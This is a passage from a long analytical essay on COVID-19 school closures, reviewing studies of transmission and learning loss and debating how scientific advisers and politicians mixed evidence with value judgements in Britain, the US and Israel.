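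Japanese municipalities made their own decisions about schools, so Fukumoto and his co-authors could compare those that closed them with those that did not. On 6 April 2020, for example, 256 of the municipalities in their data had closed all their schools and 483 had kept them all open. The researchers matched each municipality with open schools to one with closed schools that was similar in past infections, location and 39 social, economic and political characteristics. They could also allow for other restrictions, because prefectures, a higher level of government, set those. They then compared new cases for three weeks. Cases were rarely significantly lower where schools had closed, and the same was true for the other dates they studied between March and May.

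Fukumoto and colleagues titled their paper "No causal effect", but in the text they say only that they found no evidence that closures reduced the spread. Endo (2024) objects to the title in a reanalysis called *‘Not finding causal effect’ is not ‘finding no causal effect’*. The distinction matters because Japan had few cases that spring. If a town has three cases in a week, a 15% reduction is almost impossible to detect, and SAGE's modellers had expected a reduction of only that size in Britain. Fukumoto and colleagues also acknowledge that closures may have worked in other countries, or later against new variants.

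Sweden kept preschools and compulsory schools, for ages 6 to 15, open throughout the spring and enforced attendance in the compulsory years, while upper secondary schools moved online, according to *Children in the household and risk of severe COVID-19*. In *The effects of school closures on SARS-CoV-2 among parents and teachers* (2021), Jonas Vlachos, Edvin Hertegård and Helena Svaleryd used this split to compare parents whose youngest child was in the last year of lower secondary school with parents whose youngest was a year older and studying at home. These families should be alike in most other ways.

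Parents of the children who still went to school had 17% higher odds of testing positive. Teachers in the open lower secondary schools were about twice as likely to test positive as those teaching online, and their partners had somewhat higher odds too. The study suggests that open schools did little to spread the virus through Swedish society but exposed the people who worked in them to substantial extra risk. It is weaker evidence about primary schools, since it compares teenagers with slightly older teenagers.

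Research elsewhere also found more infections among teachers. *Was the risk of death among the population of teachers* cites a Scottish study in which teachers' risk of a COVID-19 diagnosis was 40% higher than the general population's when schools were open, and a Finnish study in which it was 50% to 70% higher.

Teachers were nevertheless less likely than other people to die of COVID-19. According to Office for National Statistics figures quoted by Whitty, the death rate among teaching and education professionals was 18.4 per 100,000 men and 9.8 per 100,000 women, compared with 31.4 and 16.8 among people of the same age and sex. Ministers could not infer from these figures, published in January 2021, that classrooms were safe, because most English pupils had been at home for several months of the preceding year and teachers may be healthier than average. The twofold difference in Sweden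 is better evidence of how open schools affect teachers' risk of infection, because it compares teachers with other teachers.

American schools provided a harder test in autumn 2020, when the virus was widespread. *The association of opening K–12 schools with the spread of COVID-19 in the United States* (Victor Chernozhukov, Hiroyuki Kasahara and Paul Schrimpf, 2021) compared counties that opened schools in person with counties that taught remotely. Cases grew about 5 percentage points faster in counties that opened in person, with a standard error of 2 points. That is the difference between growth of 10% and growth of 15%. The association was stronger where schools didn't require staff to wear masks.

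The researchers controlled for other restrictions, past infections and fixed differences between counties, but a county that reopened its schools may also have relaxed in ways that nobody recorded. For example, parents who no longer have a child at home can go back to the office. Their return would still be a consequence of opening the schools, but a government could prevent some of it without closing them.

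Reopening schools seems to spread the virus much less when few people have it. Norway reopened its schools after six weeks, and *Reopening schools in a context of low COVID-19 contagion* (Godøy, Grøtting and Hart, 2022) found no evidence of more infections among pupils, parents or teachers overall, though there were signs of a small, temporary rise among upper secondary teachers. In Pakistan, by contrast, *School closures help reduce the spread of COVID-19* (Mueed, Aliani and colleagues, 2022) found that cases fell faster in Islamabad, which closed its schools completely, than in Peshawar, which closed them partially. But its estimate after ten days ranged from 196 fewer daily cases to 18 more. Both this title and the Japanese paper's are stronger than the numbers support, in opposite directions.

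These results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Classrooms spread little virus when few people in the town are infected, and they spread less when teachers wear masks. The evidence fits a modest effect of open schools on infections, one that depends on local conditions and falls most heavily on teachers. Even a modest effect could matter if hospitals were nearly full, so the studies don't rule out every closure, but they make it hard to justify keeping primary schools shut for a year in places with few infections.

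### What children lost

The clearest early evidence on learning came from the Netherlands, where primary pupils take national tests twice a year. In 2020 they took one set just before schools closed for eight weeks and another soon after they reopened. In *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen used results from about 350,000 pupils to compare progress that spring with progress in the previous three years. Pupils fell about three percentile points behind where they would have been, so a child in the middle of the national ranking would have slipped to about the 47th percentile.

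The researchers estimated the learning loss at a fifth of a school year, about as long as the schools were shut, which means the average pupil learned almost nothing at home. Losses were up to 60% larger among children whose parents had little education. The Netherlands had a short closure and excellent internet access, so other countries could expect to do worse.

Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell pooled 42 studies from 15 countries in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023). On average, pupils had lost about 35% of a normal year's learning. The losses were larger in maths than in reading, and larger among poorer children. Most of the loss appeared early in the pandemic, and pupils had not made it up by the time of the later studies.

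None of this proves that closures were responsible. The same children also lost grandparents, saw their parents lose jobs, and missed lessons because they or their teachers were ill. To isolate the effect of closures, we need to compare children who went through the same pandemic with different amounts of school.

In *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores* (2023), Rebecca Jack, Clare Halloran, James Okun and Emily Oster studied pass rates on state tests in 11 American states. Between 2019 and 2021 these fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points in maths and 6.8 in English. The researchers compared districts in the same state and local labour market, where families faced similar infection rates and job losses. They estimated that the fall was 13.4 points smaller in maths, and 8.3 points smaller in English, in districts that taught fully in person than in those that never did.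 In-person teaching made more difference in districts with more Black pupils, although Black parents had been especially wary of reopening.

This is strong evidence that remote schooling caused much of the damage, but neighbouring districts can still differ. Districts whose families could cope well with the pandemic might have been more willing to open their schools. Some pupils also didn't sit the 2021 tests, particularly in districts that taught remotely.

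Sweden is a useful comparison because its younger pupils stayed in school. *No learning loss in Sweden during the pandemic* (Hallin and colleagues, 2022) found that children in the first three years of primary school read as well as earlier pupils had. But when Swedish 15-year-olds took PISA, an international test, in 2022, they scored 20 points lower in maths than 15-year-olds had in 2018. The average fall across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 15 points. Most of the Swedish teenagers had been in lower secondary school in spring 2020, when it was open. Something other than national school closures must have contributed to the fall in their scores, and it may have contributed to falls elsewhere.

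Later tests are still harder to interpret. In American results released in January 2025, eighth-graders' maths scores were 8 points below 2019 and had not improved since 2022. Reading scores for fourth- and eighth-graders were 5 points below 2019, and 2 points of that drop came after 2022, when almost every school was open. Reading scores had also been falling before the pandemic. Pupils who missed the foundations in 2020 may have struggled more each year, but absence, smartphones and weaker teaching are also plausible causes. In England's 2025 tests for 11-year-olds, who were five or six when schools first closed, 74% reached the expected standard in maths, down from 79% in 2019. The share reaching it in reading rose from 73% to 75%.

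Test scores measure only part of what children lost. A paper that SAGE considered in November 2020 reported that one in six children aged 5 to 16 had a probable mental disorder that year, up from one in nine in 2017. It stated with high confidence that closures harmed children's mental and physical health, but the rise also reflects the pandemic, the rest of lockdown and other changes since 2017. The Children's Rights Alliance for England quotes Hallett's finding that incidents of death or serious harm to children under one were 31% higher in April to September 2020 than in the same months of 2019. Because children that young aren't in school, this is better evidence about lockdown as a whole. On schools, Hallett said that teachers often notice when an older child is being abused, and they couldn't do so when most children were at home.

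Some researchers have tried to estimate how many years of life will be lost because children missed school. An American modelling study put the figure for primary school closures at more than 5 million. People with more education live longer on average, but that doesn't mean missing a term at age eight shortens a life in proportion. Someone who distrusts Report 9's no-action scenario has at least as much reason to distrust this estimate.

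### England after the first wave

By the summer of 2020, England's advisers were urging ministers to open schools. On 9 July SAGE agreed that children faced a low risk from the virus and "significant harms" from closures, and that there was a strong case for prioritising schools over other establishments. In August the chief medical officers of all four nations issued a joint statement to reassure parents. They put the risk of death for an infected child aged 5 to 14 at 14 in a million, lower than for most seasonal flu. They wrote that few if any children would suffer long-term harm from catching COVID-19 at school, while many would certainly suffer such harm from missing school.

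For children alone, the decision involved almost no tradeoff. SAGE was more careful about the harder question of how much schooling children should give up to protect adults. It told ministers that they would also have to consider the health of teachers and the wider community. Other scientists disagreed about how to balance these interests, so parents could find scientists to follow on either side. In May, a self-appointed group called Independent SAGE had published a report that newspapers and school networks widely interpreted to mean that schools should stay shut.

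Ministers gave schools a high priority in November, when England's second lockdown closed pubs and left classrooms open. They were less generous to children in that autumn's "rule of six", which limited social gatherings to six people. Scotland exempted children under 12 from its version, and Wales had exempted under-11s from social distancing, but England counted every child, so a family with four children could not meet both grandparents. According to the Children's Rights Alliance for England, SAGE and some ministers had pushed for an exemption, but the top of government overruled them because it wanted "clarity and simplicity".

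In early January 2021 Boris Johnson told parents to send their children back to primary school, and many did so on Monday the 4th. He closed the schools that evening. The case for closing them was serious, since a faster-spreading variant had taken hold and English hospitals had more COVID patients than at the April peak. Vaccines had also begun to arrive, so delaying infections could save people who would soon be protected. But children missed another two months in the classroom, and by then ministers had received months of advice about how that would affect them. Hallett said in her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* that many of the failings of the first lockdown recurred later in 2020, and called this "inexcusable".

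The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has not yet published its report on children and young people. It held hearings in September and October 2025, and its *Structure of the Inquiry* gives 2027 as the publication date.

### Politics and American schools

In the United States, school districts made most of the decisions about reopening in autumn 2020. Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger studied roughly 10,000 districts in *Politics, Markets, and Pandemics* (2022) and found that local partisanship and the strength of teachers' unions explained these decisions far better than the severity of the epidemic did. Districts were more likely to teach in person if they were in Republican areas or had weaker unions. Competition also mattered, since districts were more likely to open in counties with more Catholic schools, which parents could switch to.

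Hartney and Finger conclude that "politics, far more than science" shaped what districts did. But if Republican voters cared more about schooling and liberty, and Democratic voters more about avoiding infection, an elected board that followed them was doing its job. The weak connection between districts' decisions and local infections is harder to defend, because the case for closing was stronger where more people had the virus, however a board weighed these concerns. Voters in the two parties also held different beliefs about how dangerous the virus was, so some of the partisan gap came from mistakes about facts.

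The finding about unions can also be interpreted in more than one way. Strong unions are common in large, Democratic cities, so their influence is hard to separate from that of local voters. Union members did face a higher risk of infection, and unions exist to argue for their members' interests, but pupils had no comparable organisation to argue for theirs.

The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents pediatricians, came closest to speaking for children. In June 2020 it urged that all plans for the coming school year "should start with a goal of having students physically present in school". Early in July, President Trump demanded that schools open and threatened to cut off funding to those that didn't. On 10 July the academy issued a joint statement with the two largest teachers' unions and an association of school superintendents. They still wanted children back in school, but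 now wrote that the country should "leave it to health experts to tell us when the time is best".

The evidence about children had hardly changed in two weeks. The academy had good reason to distance itself from a threat to school funding, and it never withdrew its June advice. But after arguing openly about children's interests in June, it joined a call in July for experts to choose the reopening date, which also meant letting them decide how much risk to teachers was acceptable.

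Teachers' unions soon had a chance to influence the experts directly. On 12 February 2021 the CDC published guidance that tied in-person teaching to local infection levels, which were then high in most of the country. At high levels, the agency recommended part-time attendance in primary schools and remote teaching in secondary schools that did not test widely. The agency's director, Rochelle Walensky, said that the guidance was free of political meddling.

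In May the New York Post reported on emails between the agency and the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big teachers' unions. The union had seen a draft of the guidance and suggested changes, and the agency had adopted some of its wording almost exactly. The additions included a statement that the guidance might need updating if a new variant led to high transmission, and a passage on alternative work for teachers who were at high risk or lived with someone who was. The agency replied that it routinely consults groups its guidance will affect. Republicans in Congress said the union had received unusual access.

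Both of the known additions were reasonable, and the emails don't show that the union wrote the infection thresholds that kept many schools closed. Asking teachers about rules for their own workplaces also makes sense. But parents who wanted schools open had interests at stake too, and they had no such influence over the draft. The agency would have been more honest if it had described the guidance as a compromise between evidence and interests, and said whose interests it had considered.

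### The academics who took the children's side

In April 2020, a month after the Israeli government closed every school, a dozen academics at the Hebrew University formed a group to argue on children's behalf. They included epidemiologists, a paediatrician, a biostatistician and a health policy expert. At the time, prominent government advisers were calling children "the engine of the pandemic". Paltiel, Hochner and colleagues (2021) describe the group's work in *Academic activism on behalf of children during the COVID-19 pandemic in Israel*.

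The group began with a neutral review of the evidence and concluded that children under about ten seemed less likely than adults to catch the virus and were possibly less likely to pass it on. Its members then campaigned for schools to reopen for ages 1 to 10, with small fixed groups and careful monitoring. But in August they advised against reopening in areas with many infections, and the government accepted this advice. Israel had already had a warning in May, when 153 pupils at one Jerusalem school caught the virus during a heatwave in which the authorities had waived the mask rule.

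In October 2020 the health ministry published a report suggesting that children could be super-spreaders. The academics replied that, on the ministry's own data, children were the source in fewer than 5% of super-spreading events and caught the virus from adults more often than they passed it to adults. They also objected that the ministry had counted the risk of infection but ignored the effects of closures on children. A week after their press release, senior officials invited them to a meeting. The government had previously closed schools first, but in the third wave it closed them last, after businesses. The academics admit that they can't be sure their campaign caused this change, and their account of the campaign is the only one used here.

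These epidemiologists were unusually open about mixing evidence with values, and describe their position as an ethical stance in favour of education. But they also argue that academics are well placed to promote policies because of the rigour of their work and their "perceived objectivity". The philosopher Thomas Wells, whom they quote, regards using that standing to promote policies as an abuse of trust. People believe scientists about their own subject, he reasons, because they are more likely to be right about it. In Bennett's terms, an Israeli parent could trust the epidemiologists on how often a six-year-old infects a teacher (epistemic trust) without trusting their advice on reopening the school (recommendation trust).

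## Did the advisers overreach, or did politicians hide behind them?

The Israeli academics told the public which side they supported. Critics accuse other advisers of pressing their own values on the public without admitting it, and accuse politicians of using scientists as cover for their own choices. Both charges can be true. When an adviser sounds certain about what to do and a minister promises to follow the science, it is easier for the minister to avoid blame and for the adviser to get the policy they want.

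### Ministers and the slogan

Hallett found that the slogan obscured ministers' accountability because it implied that scientists had dictated policy. Alex Thomas, the Inquiry's expert witness on political decision-making, called the slogan "very damaging" and suggested that ministers used it as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular decisions.

The two advisers who stood beside Boris Johnson didn't like the phrase either. Chris Whitty told the Inquiry that the idea was "a misunderstanding, and potentially a misleading one", since ministers also considered economic, social and diplomatic issues. Patrick Vallance thought ministers had only meant that they were listening to the evidence, but said that the phrase "elided the advice with the policy". He also remembered "a bit of dependency", with people wanting to "slightly hide behind this at times".

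Whitty and Vallance had an interest in saying this, because the slogan encouraged the public to blame scientists. But Johnson's evidence supports them. If he saw the limits of the "mantra" in February 2020, as he says, his government spent that spring repeating a phrase he already knew was inadequate.

For most of that spring, the public also couldn't check the science that ministers were following. The government released a first batch of SAGE papers on 20 March, but it didn't publish the minutes until 29 May, ten weeks after it announced that schools would close. Earlier governments had kept SAGE minutes private until an emergency was over. Most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication, and Vallance started the process that led to it.

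The government never published its economic advice in the same way. Angela McLean, who later succeeded Vallance, pointed out that scientists stood next to ministers at press conferences while nobody represented the other evidence. Yet Hallett found that economic considerations were a significant factor when ministers eased England's restrictions in the summer of 2020. Ministers were weighing infections against income, but the public mostly saw only the scientific advice.

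Some of the deference may have come from confusion rather than a wish to escape blame. After a meeting about schools in May 2020, Vallance wrote in his diary that the prime minister was "clearly bamboozled". In June he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Doubling a child's risk of dying may be worth it for a term of school if the risk rises from one in a million to two in a million, but not if it rises from one in ten to two in ten. Someone who can't tell these cases apart can't weigh the risk against the schooling, and may be relieved to let a scientist do it.

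Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, rejected the criticism. He told the Inquiry that scientists gave advice and politicians considered it before deciding. Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, also defended the phrase, saying, "It was true to say that we were following the science."

Swann is right about who made the decisions, but critics of the slogan mostly object to what it led people to believe. Northern Ireland is also a poor example of politicians carefully considering the evidence. Scientific advice reached the other ministers there only through Swann's own department, and they never received the minutes of the local advisory group. Arlene Foster suspected that the department was reluctant to show them the raw material. But Hallett found no evidence that the ministers had asked for the group's papers or SAGE's.

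### "Above my pay grade"

Some American governors disclaimed responsibility more openly. In April 2020 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson asked Phil Murphy, the governor of New Jersey, how he could defend the arrest of 15 Jewish people for worshipping in a synagogue. According to *Recalling the twisted tyranny of 'follow the science'*, an opinion column in the Washington Examiner, Murphy answered, "That's above my pay grade". He said he "wasn't thinking of the Bill of Rights when we did this", and that, according to the science, people had to stay away from each other.

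The Bill of Rights protects freedom of worship, and every governor swears to support the Constitution. Murphy could have argued that the danger justified a temporary limit on religious services, and many people would have agreed. Instead he talked as if it were someone else's job to decide whether the limit was justified, though no epidemiologist could have decided that for him.

That same month Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, said, "let the professionals tell us when it's safe to reopen". Whether reopening is safe is partly a value judgment, though it sounds like something professionals can measure. They might estimate that reopening restaurants would lead to 50 more deaths a month (an invented figure), but whether to call that safe depends on how much the restaurants matter.

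Members of Congress were still deferring to experts in 2023. When House Republicans introduced a bill to end the travel ban on unvaccinated foreigners, Democratic leaders argued in a memo that the decision "should be made by public health experts". In March 2020 politicians could at least say that they had no time to think, but they no longer had that excuse three years later. Deciding who may enter the country is also an ordinary job for a legislature.

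These politicians' statements are better evidence of how they wanted to appear than of how they made decisions. The Washington Examiner column claims that executives in every state "handed the keys of government over" to infectious disease experts. But the columnist also thinks that politicians kept schools closed to please teachers' unions, and a governor who did that was using the experts as cover.

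The pattern of decisions also suggests that governors were choosing for themselves. In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *How Policymakers and Experts Failed the COVID test*, Princeton political scientist Frances Lee says that stay-at-home orders lasted about 30 days on average in Republican states and about 73 in Democratic ones. Differences between the states' outbreaks may explain some of this gap, but governors of both parties could read the same research.

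Many states also reopened bars and restaurants before schools, over the objections of many public health experts. In *Reflections and Revisionism*, the law professor Wendy Parmet (2026) sees Nevada's decision to reopen casinos while still restricting church services as a sign of the hospitality industry's influence. Whatever the reason, a governor who puts casinos ahead of churches is making a value judgment that did not come from epidemiologists.

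### How SAGE's advice came to include value weights

The charge against advisers is harder to assess, because advice can depend on a value judgement that nobody meant to make. The Government Office for Science, which provided SAGE's secretariat, told the Inquiry that SAGE's role was "to provide advice, not to make decisions", and that it was not there to tell ministers what to do. This describes most of SAGE's work fairly. But when SAGE advised the government to close schools in March 2020, it was telling ministers what to do, and its advice depended on the judgement that protecting intensive care was worth a harm to children that SAGE hadn't estimated.

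SAGE's participants can reasonably reply that ministers had left them to guess at the government's priorities. Hallett reports the same problem in Wales, where Robert Hoyle, a government scientist, asked at his first advisory meeting what the strategy was. The answer was essentially to reduce harm, and he was "never convinced that it was any clearer than that". Everybody shared that aim, but advisers needed to know which harms ministers most wanted to reduce when reducing one would increase another. If ministers wouldn't tell them, advisers had to make their own assumptions.

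SAGE's habit of reporting a consensus may also have narrowed ministers' choices. Its minutes gave a central view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling group, worried that this would "channel policy decisions along a particular route". Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, thought the alternative was worse, because a prime minister who heard conflicting opinions would ask which scientist to listen to and end up relying on one person's view.

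Van-Tam gives a good reason for scientists to settle disputes about R before they brief the prime minister, but it doesn't apply to disputes about which harms matter most, because the prime minister can decide those without working out which scientist is right. Johnson sought other opinions at least once, in September 2020, when he met dissenting scientists and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. He therefore can't say that SAGE had hidden every alternative from him.

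### The protest letter

Scientists outside government sometimes mixed evidence and values more freely. In June 2020, more than 1,200 American health professionals and others signed an open letter about the mass protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis. They wrote that they did not condemn the gatherings as risky for spreading COVID-19, and supported them as vital to public health. They advised protesters to wear masks and keep their distance. They added that this was not a permissive stance on all gatherings, particularly protests against stay-at-home orders.

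A marcher's risk of infection depends on masks, crowding and shouting, not on the march's cause. Protesters against lockdown may have worn fewer masks, but the signatories treated them differently from protesters against racism mainly because they thought the latter had the better cause. They argued that racism shortens Black Americans' lives, so opposing it is also a health measure.

Many people will agree that racism kills and that the protests were justified, but a specialist in infectious disease has no special ability to predict whether a march will change how the police behave. Even if she could predict it perfectly, she would have no more right than anyone else to decide that this cause was worth some infections and that a funeral was not. A woman whom the rules had forced to watch her father's burial on a screen in April could support the protesters and still wonder why health professionals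 had made an exception for them.

The letter would have been much less objectionable if its signatories had written as citizens who thought the cause was worth the risk. Doctors have the same right as everybody else to support a protest. But they presented this judgement as part of public health, where readers were used to deferring to them. The letter is only weak evidence about official advisers, though, since it was not government advice.

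### Two declarations in one month

In October 2020 two groups of scientists made opposite recommendations within a fortnight. Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford wrote the first, the Great Barrington Declaration. They proposed "focused protection", which meant shielding old and ill people while everyone else returned to something like normal life. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they claimed that infections among low-risk people would sooner bring about herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune that the epidemic stops growing. They expected this to reduce the risk for everybody.

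The John Snow Memorandum, published in *The Lancet*, called this approach a dangerous fallacy without scientific support. It argued that governments should keep infections low until vaccines arrived.

Much of the dispute was about facts. Parmet cites an estimate that over 176 million Americans, more than half the population, had at least one condition putting them at high risk. Supporters of the declaration could answer that age mattered far more than most of these conditions. But old people live with younger relatives and depend on carers with families of their own, and Parmet complains that the declaration didn't explain how to protect them in practice. She also points out that deaths continued long after nearly all legal restrictions had ended, which suggests that herd immunity was much further off than the declaration had implied.

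The factual case for waiting also grew stronger within weeks, because the first vaccines arrived that December.

Still, no study could have settled the whole dispute. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya called keeping students out of school a grave injustice, which is a moral claim. Parmet also makes a moral claim when she objects to a policy that "asked no sacrifice from those who were least vulnerable". The John Snow Memorandum acknowledged that lockdowns had done serious harm, but said the evidence was very clear that controlling the virus was the best way to protect societies and economies. That judgment depends partly on how much a lost year at university counts against an earlier death. A 20-year-old and her grandmother might answer differently, or each might give the other's interests more weight than we'd expect.

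Both groups, then, used the authority of science to support a judgment about how to balance harms. This makes the official response to the declaration look worse. Lee and Macedo's *Restoring Trust in Public Health* (2024) criticises Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, for dismissing the declaration's authors as "fringe epidemiologists". Whether most epidemiologists reject a view is relevant when the dispute is over how many infected people die, but much less so when it is over how much to ask of the young, where a view that is rare among epidemiologists can be common among voters.

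Parmet has little sympathy for the declaration, but she too is troubled by Collins's and Anthony Fauci's efforts to quell the debate. She adds that scientists kept arguing anyway. Still, the two officials should not have tried to end the part of the debate that was about values.

### What Fauci said about his own role

Fauci described his job differently at different times. On 12 May 2020 he testified by video to a Senate committee as a member of the White House coronavirus task force. Senator Rand Paul told him, "I don't think you're the one person that gets to make a decision" (The Hill, *Fauci to Paul*, 2020). Fauci said he had never claimed to be. He called himself "a scientist, a physician, and a public health official" and added, "I don't give advice about economic things" (BuzzFeed News, *Anthony Fauci And Rand Paul Had A Tense Exchange*).

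In one sense this was true, because he didn't estimate what closures would cost. But earlier in the same hearing, according to the U.S. Senate record, he had urged states to follow the federal guidelines on reopening, under which infections were supposed to fall for 14 days before a state entered the first phase. He warned that the consequences of skipping such checkpoints "could be really serious".

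Advice to keep a restaurant closed for another two weeks is economic advice to its owner. Fauci could honestly say that he knew little about her finances, but the guidelines still implied that the extra safety was worth her lost income. The guidelines were the Trump administration's, not his alone, so he may have thought that someone else had already weighed the costs.

Paul, too, confused the question of who should decide with the question of what would happen. He was right that Fauci shouldn't make the decision, but he also predicted that there would be no surge and said "the facts will bear this out". Infections rose steeply across the American South that summer.

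By November 2021 Fauci was getting death threats, and Senator Ted Cruz had told the attorney general to prosecute him. In a CBS News interview (*Transcript*, 2021), Fauci said his critics were "really criticizing science because I represent science". He was talking partly about people who spread lies about the virus and the vaccines. He had a point about them, because someone who denies that the vaccines saved lives is rejecting strong evidence, whoever presents it.

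But Fauci also expressed value judgements in that interview, and he presented one of them as a fact. He said "there's one thing we know for sure", which was that 70,000 to 80,000 infections a day was "an unacceptable level". Scientists can't establish by observation alone that a number of infections is unacceptable. Fauci wanted fewer than 10,000 a day, for the sensible medical reason that people whose immunity has faded are safer when there is less virus around. That is a reason to want fewer infections, but it doesn't settle how much a country should give up to achieve that.

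If Fauci represents science, someone who would accept 30,000 infections a day in exchange for fewer restrictions seems to be attacking science, when she may only disagree with him about what matters. He was more careful elsewhere in the CBS News interview. When the interviewer asked whether schools would require children to have the vaccine, he said he didn't know. He added that as "a public health person" he would push for vaccinating vulnerable people quickly, which made clear to viewers that he was making the recommendation from a public health perspective.

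Fauci had no legal power to close a school. Looking back on his role in 2023, he said, "Show me a school that I shut down", and explained that he had given a public health recommendation and other people had made a decision based on it. A Washington Examiner columnist accepts that this is true but thinks it may be disingenuous.

This defence is hard to reconcile with the one from 2021. If mayors and governors closed the schools after weighing Fauci's advice against other things, people who criticised the closures were criticising those officials, not science. Fauci's 2023 account is better. He would have helped the public more by giving it in 2020, every time he recommended something, because many people took his recommendations as the answer to what the country should do.

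### Macedo and Lee's case against the experts

Lee and her Princeton colleague Stephen Macedo, a political theorist, made the most prominent academic case against the experts in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They begin with the pandemic plans that governments and health agencies made before 2020. The World Health Organization's 2019 plan, for example, rated the evidence for measures like school closures as very weak. At a seminar that Penn LDI reported on, Macedo said planners had also warned that leaders would be tempted to use such measures to show that they were in charge.

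In Macedo and Lee's account, Western governments dropped these plans in March 2020 and copied China, and then each other. They blame groupthink among the "laptop class", educated people who could work from home. They think this group paid too little attention to the roughly one-third of the workforce who had to keep going in to work so that the rest could stay at home. They also accuse scientists and journalists of treating dissenters as dangerous.

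Their view of the slogan is close to Hallett's. Macedo says in the Niskanen Center interview that "follow the science" brushed aside tradeoffs such as the one between the value of going to church on Sunday and the risk. He thinks the public should have had more say, since it had to live with the result. Lee says politicians are responsible for their decisions and have a duty to question experts, although most of the book's criticism is of scientists and other academics.

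Parmet replies that Macedo and Lee blame the wrong people. Neither side is neutral. Parmet helped write a March 2020 open letter that Macedo and Lee cite as evidence that experts changed their minds, and Macedo and Lee had publicly backed Bhattacharya to run the National Institutes of Health, a job he later got.

Her best argument is that governors set the rules, and 26 of the 50 were Republicans. By the summer of 2020 most of them had policies closer to the Great Barrington Declaration than to what its critics wanted. Professors may have won arguments in journals, but they had no power to keep bars closed in Georgia. Lee agrees, and said at the Pennsylvania seminar that governors were the most important policymakers because federal officials only gave advice. The record contradicts the claim that experts ran the United States in 2020.

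Parmet is less convincing about the change of mind. She says that she and her colleagues had opposed quarantines aimed at particular groups, and feared that officials would single out people of Chinese origin, but that rules for everybody were different. The distinction is real and may clear her of hypocrisy. But the World Health Organization had also doubted rules for everybody, so the distinction doesn't explain why so many experts became confident so quickly that such rules would work.

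In *Macedo and Lee's "In Covid's Wake"*, a review on the legal blog Balkinization, Stephen Griffin (2025) argues that the book's criticism of overconfident scientists succeeds but its criticism of the governments they advised largely fails. He borrows two tests from American constitutional law. Few laws survive "strict scrutiny", but a law passes the "rational basis" test if the government had some reasonable ground for it. Griffin says Macedo and Lee apply strict scrutiny to what governments did and the rational basis test to what dissenters proposed. In his view, all the most important government decisions pass the rational basis test, because even Macedo and Lee concede that short lockdowns had some earlier support.

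Griffin is right that the two sides should face the same test, but an easy test tells us very little. A government can have reasonable grounds for a lockdown in March and still fail to ask in June whether it is worth continuing, and Griffin accepts that lockdowns generally went on too long. He also says that American governments rarely weigh the downsides before they act in a crisis, citing the Iraq War. That pattern makes the failure of 2020 look more normal, but it isn't reassuring.

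Both reviewers complain that Macedo and Lee say little about President Trump. Griffin points out that Fauci ultimately worked for Trump, who could have asked for broader advice and used federal money to influence the states. Parmet raises the possibility, but doesn't show, that some progressives supported longer closures because conservative media were discouraging milder measures like masks. The omission matters for assigning blame because narrow advice does more damage when the person receiving it doesn't ask for other advice.

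Macedo and Lee's claim that restrictions made no measurable difference to death rates before vaccines is one of their weakest. It relies on comparing states, but Parmet notes that people carry infections across state lines and that Macedo and Lee don't seem to have controlled for how closely people followed the rules. Bendavid and Patel's thousands of models gave conflicting results, which is another reason for caution.

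Their claim about hidden value judgements holds up much better, and the critics mostly accept it. Parmet agrees that the interests of schoolchildren "were often undervalued", and that epidemiologists and doctors lack expertise about the legal and ethical implications of policies. This mainly concedes that the experts lack knowledge. She comes closer to addressing their lack of authority to make value judgements when she adds that other voices need to inform policy.

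She also sees a problem with Macedo and Lee's advice that experts should "stay in their lane". They condemn epidemiologists for ignoring the social costs of restrictions, but an epidemiologist who counted only infections and deaths may have been trying to follow that advice. Governors and ministers were responsible for asking other people about the costs and then comparing the answers. This defence applies to an epidemiologist who only estimates how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, but not to one who also recommends the lockdown, because someone who has left the costs to others can't know that the lockdown is worth them.

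## What form did the backlash take, and what caused it?

In September 2022, well before Macedo and Lee made the argument in a book, 51% of Americans said that scientists should establish sound facts and stay out of policy debates, up from 39% in May 2020. The backlash also reached legislatures, courts and the advisers' own homes, and it helped put critics of lockdown in charge of American health agencies. Many of those critics think the experts caused the backlash by presenting their own priorities as science. That explanation fits some of the evidence, but so do several others.

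### Trust in scientists and support for their role in policy

For years, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has asked Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests, and whether scientists should take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the latest answers on confidence. *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024) reports the latest answers available for this report on scientists' role in policy debates.

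| | Jan 2019 | Spring 2020 | Sept 2022 | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least a fair amount of confidence** | 86% | 87% | 77% | 76% | 77% |
| Republicans | 82% | 85% | 63% | 66% | 65% |
| Democrats | 91% | 91% | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| **Want an active policy role** | 60% | 60% | 48% | 51% | – |
| Republicans | 43% | 43% | 29% | 35% | – |
| Democrats | 73% | 75% | 66% | 67% | – |

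Nearly all of the decline in confidence in scientists was among Republicans. But Democrats' support for scientists taking part in policy debates also fell by nine points between 2020 and 2022, while their confidence in scientists barely changed. Some Democrats evidently still believed that scientists meant well but wanted them to be less involved in policy debates.

In both 2019 and 2024, 89% of Americans said "intelligent" described research scientists well, while the share who called them honest fell from 71% to 65% (Pew Research Center, 2024). The question about intelligence comes close to measuring whether people think scientists know their subject, which neither of the earlier questions measures.

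The fall in confidence also looks smaller over a longer period, because the early pandemic was a high point. In 2016, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, about the same as now. Pew has changed how it conducts the survey since then, so this comparison is rough. The gap between the parties has widened much more clearly, from 9 points in 2019 to 25 in 2025.

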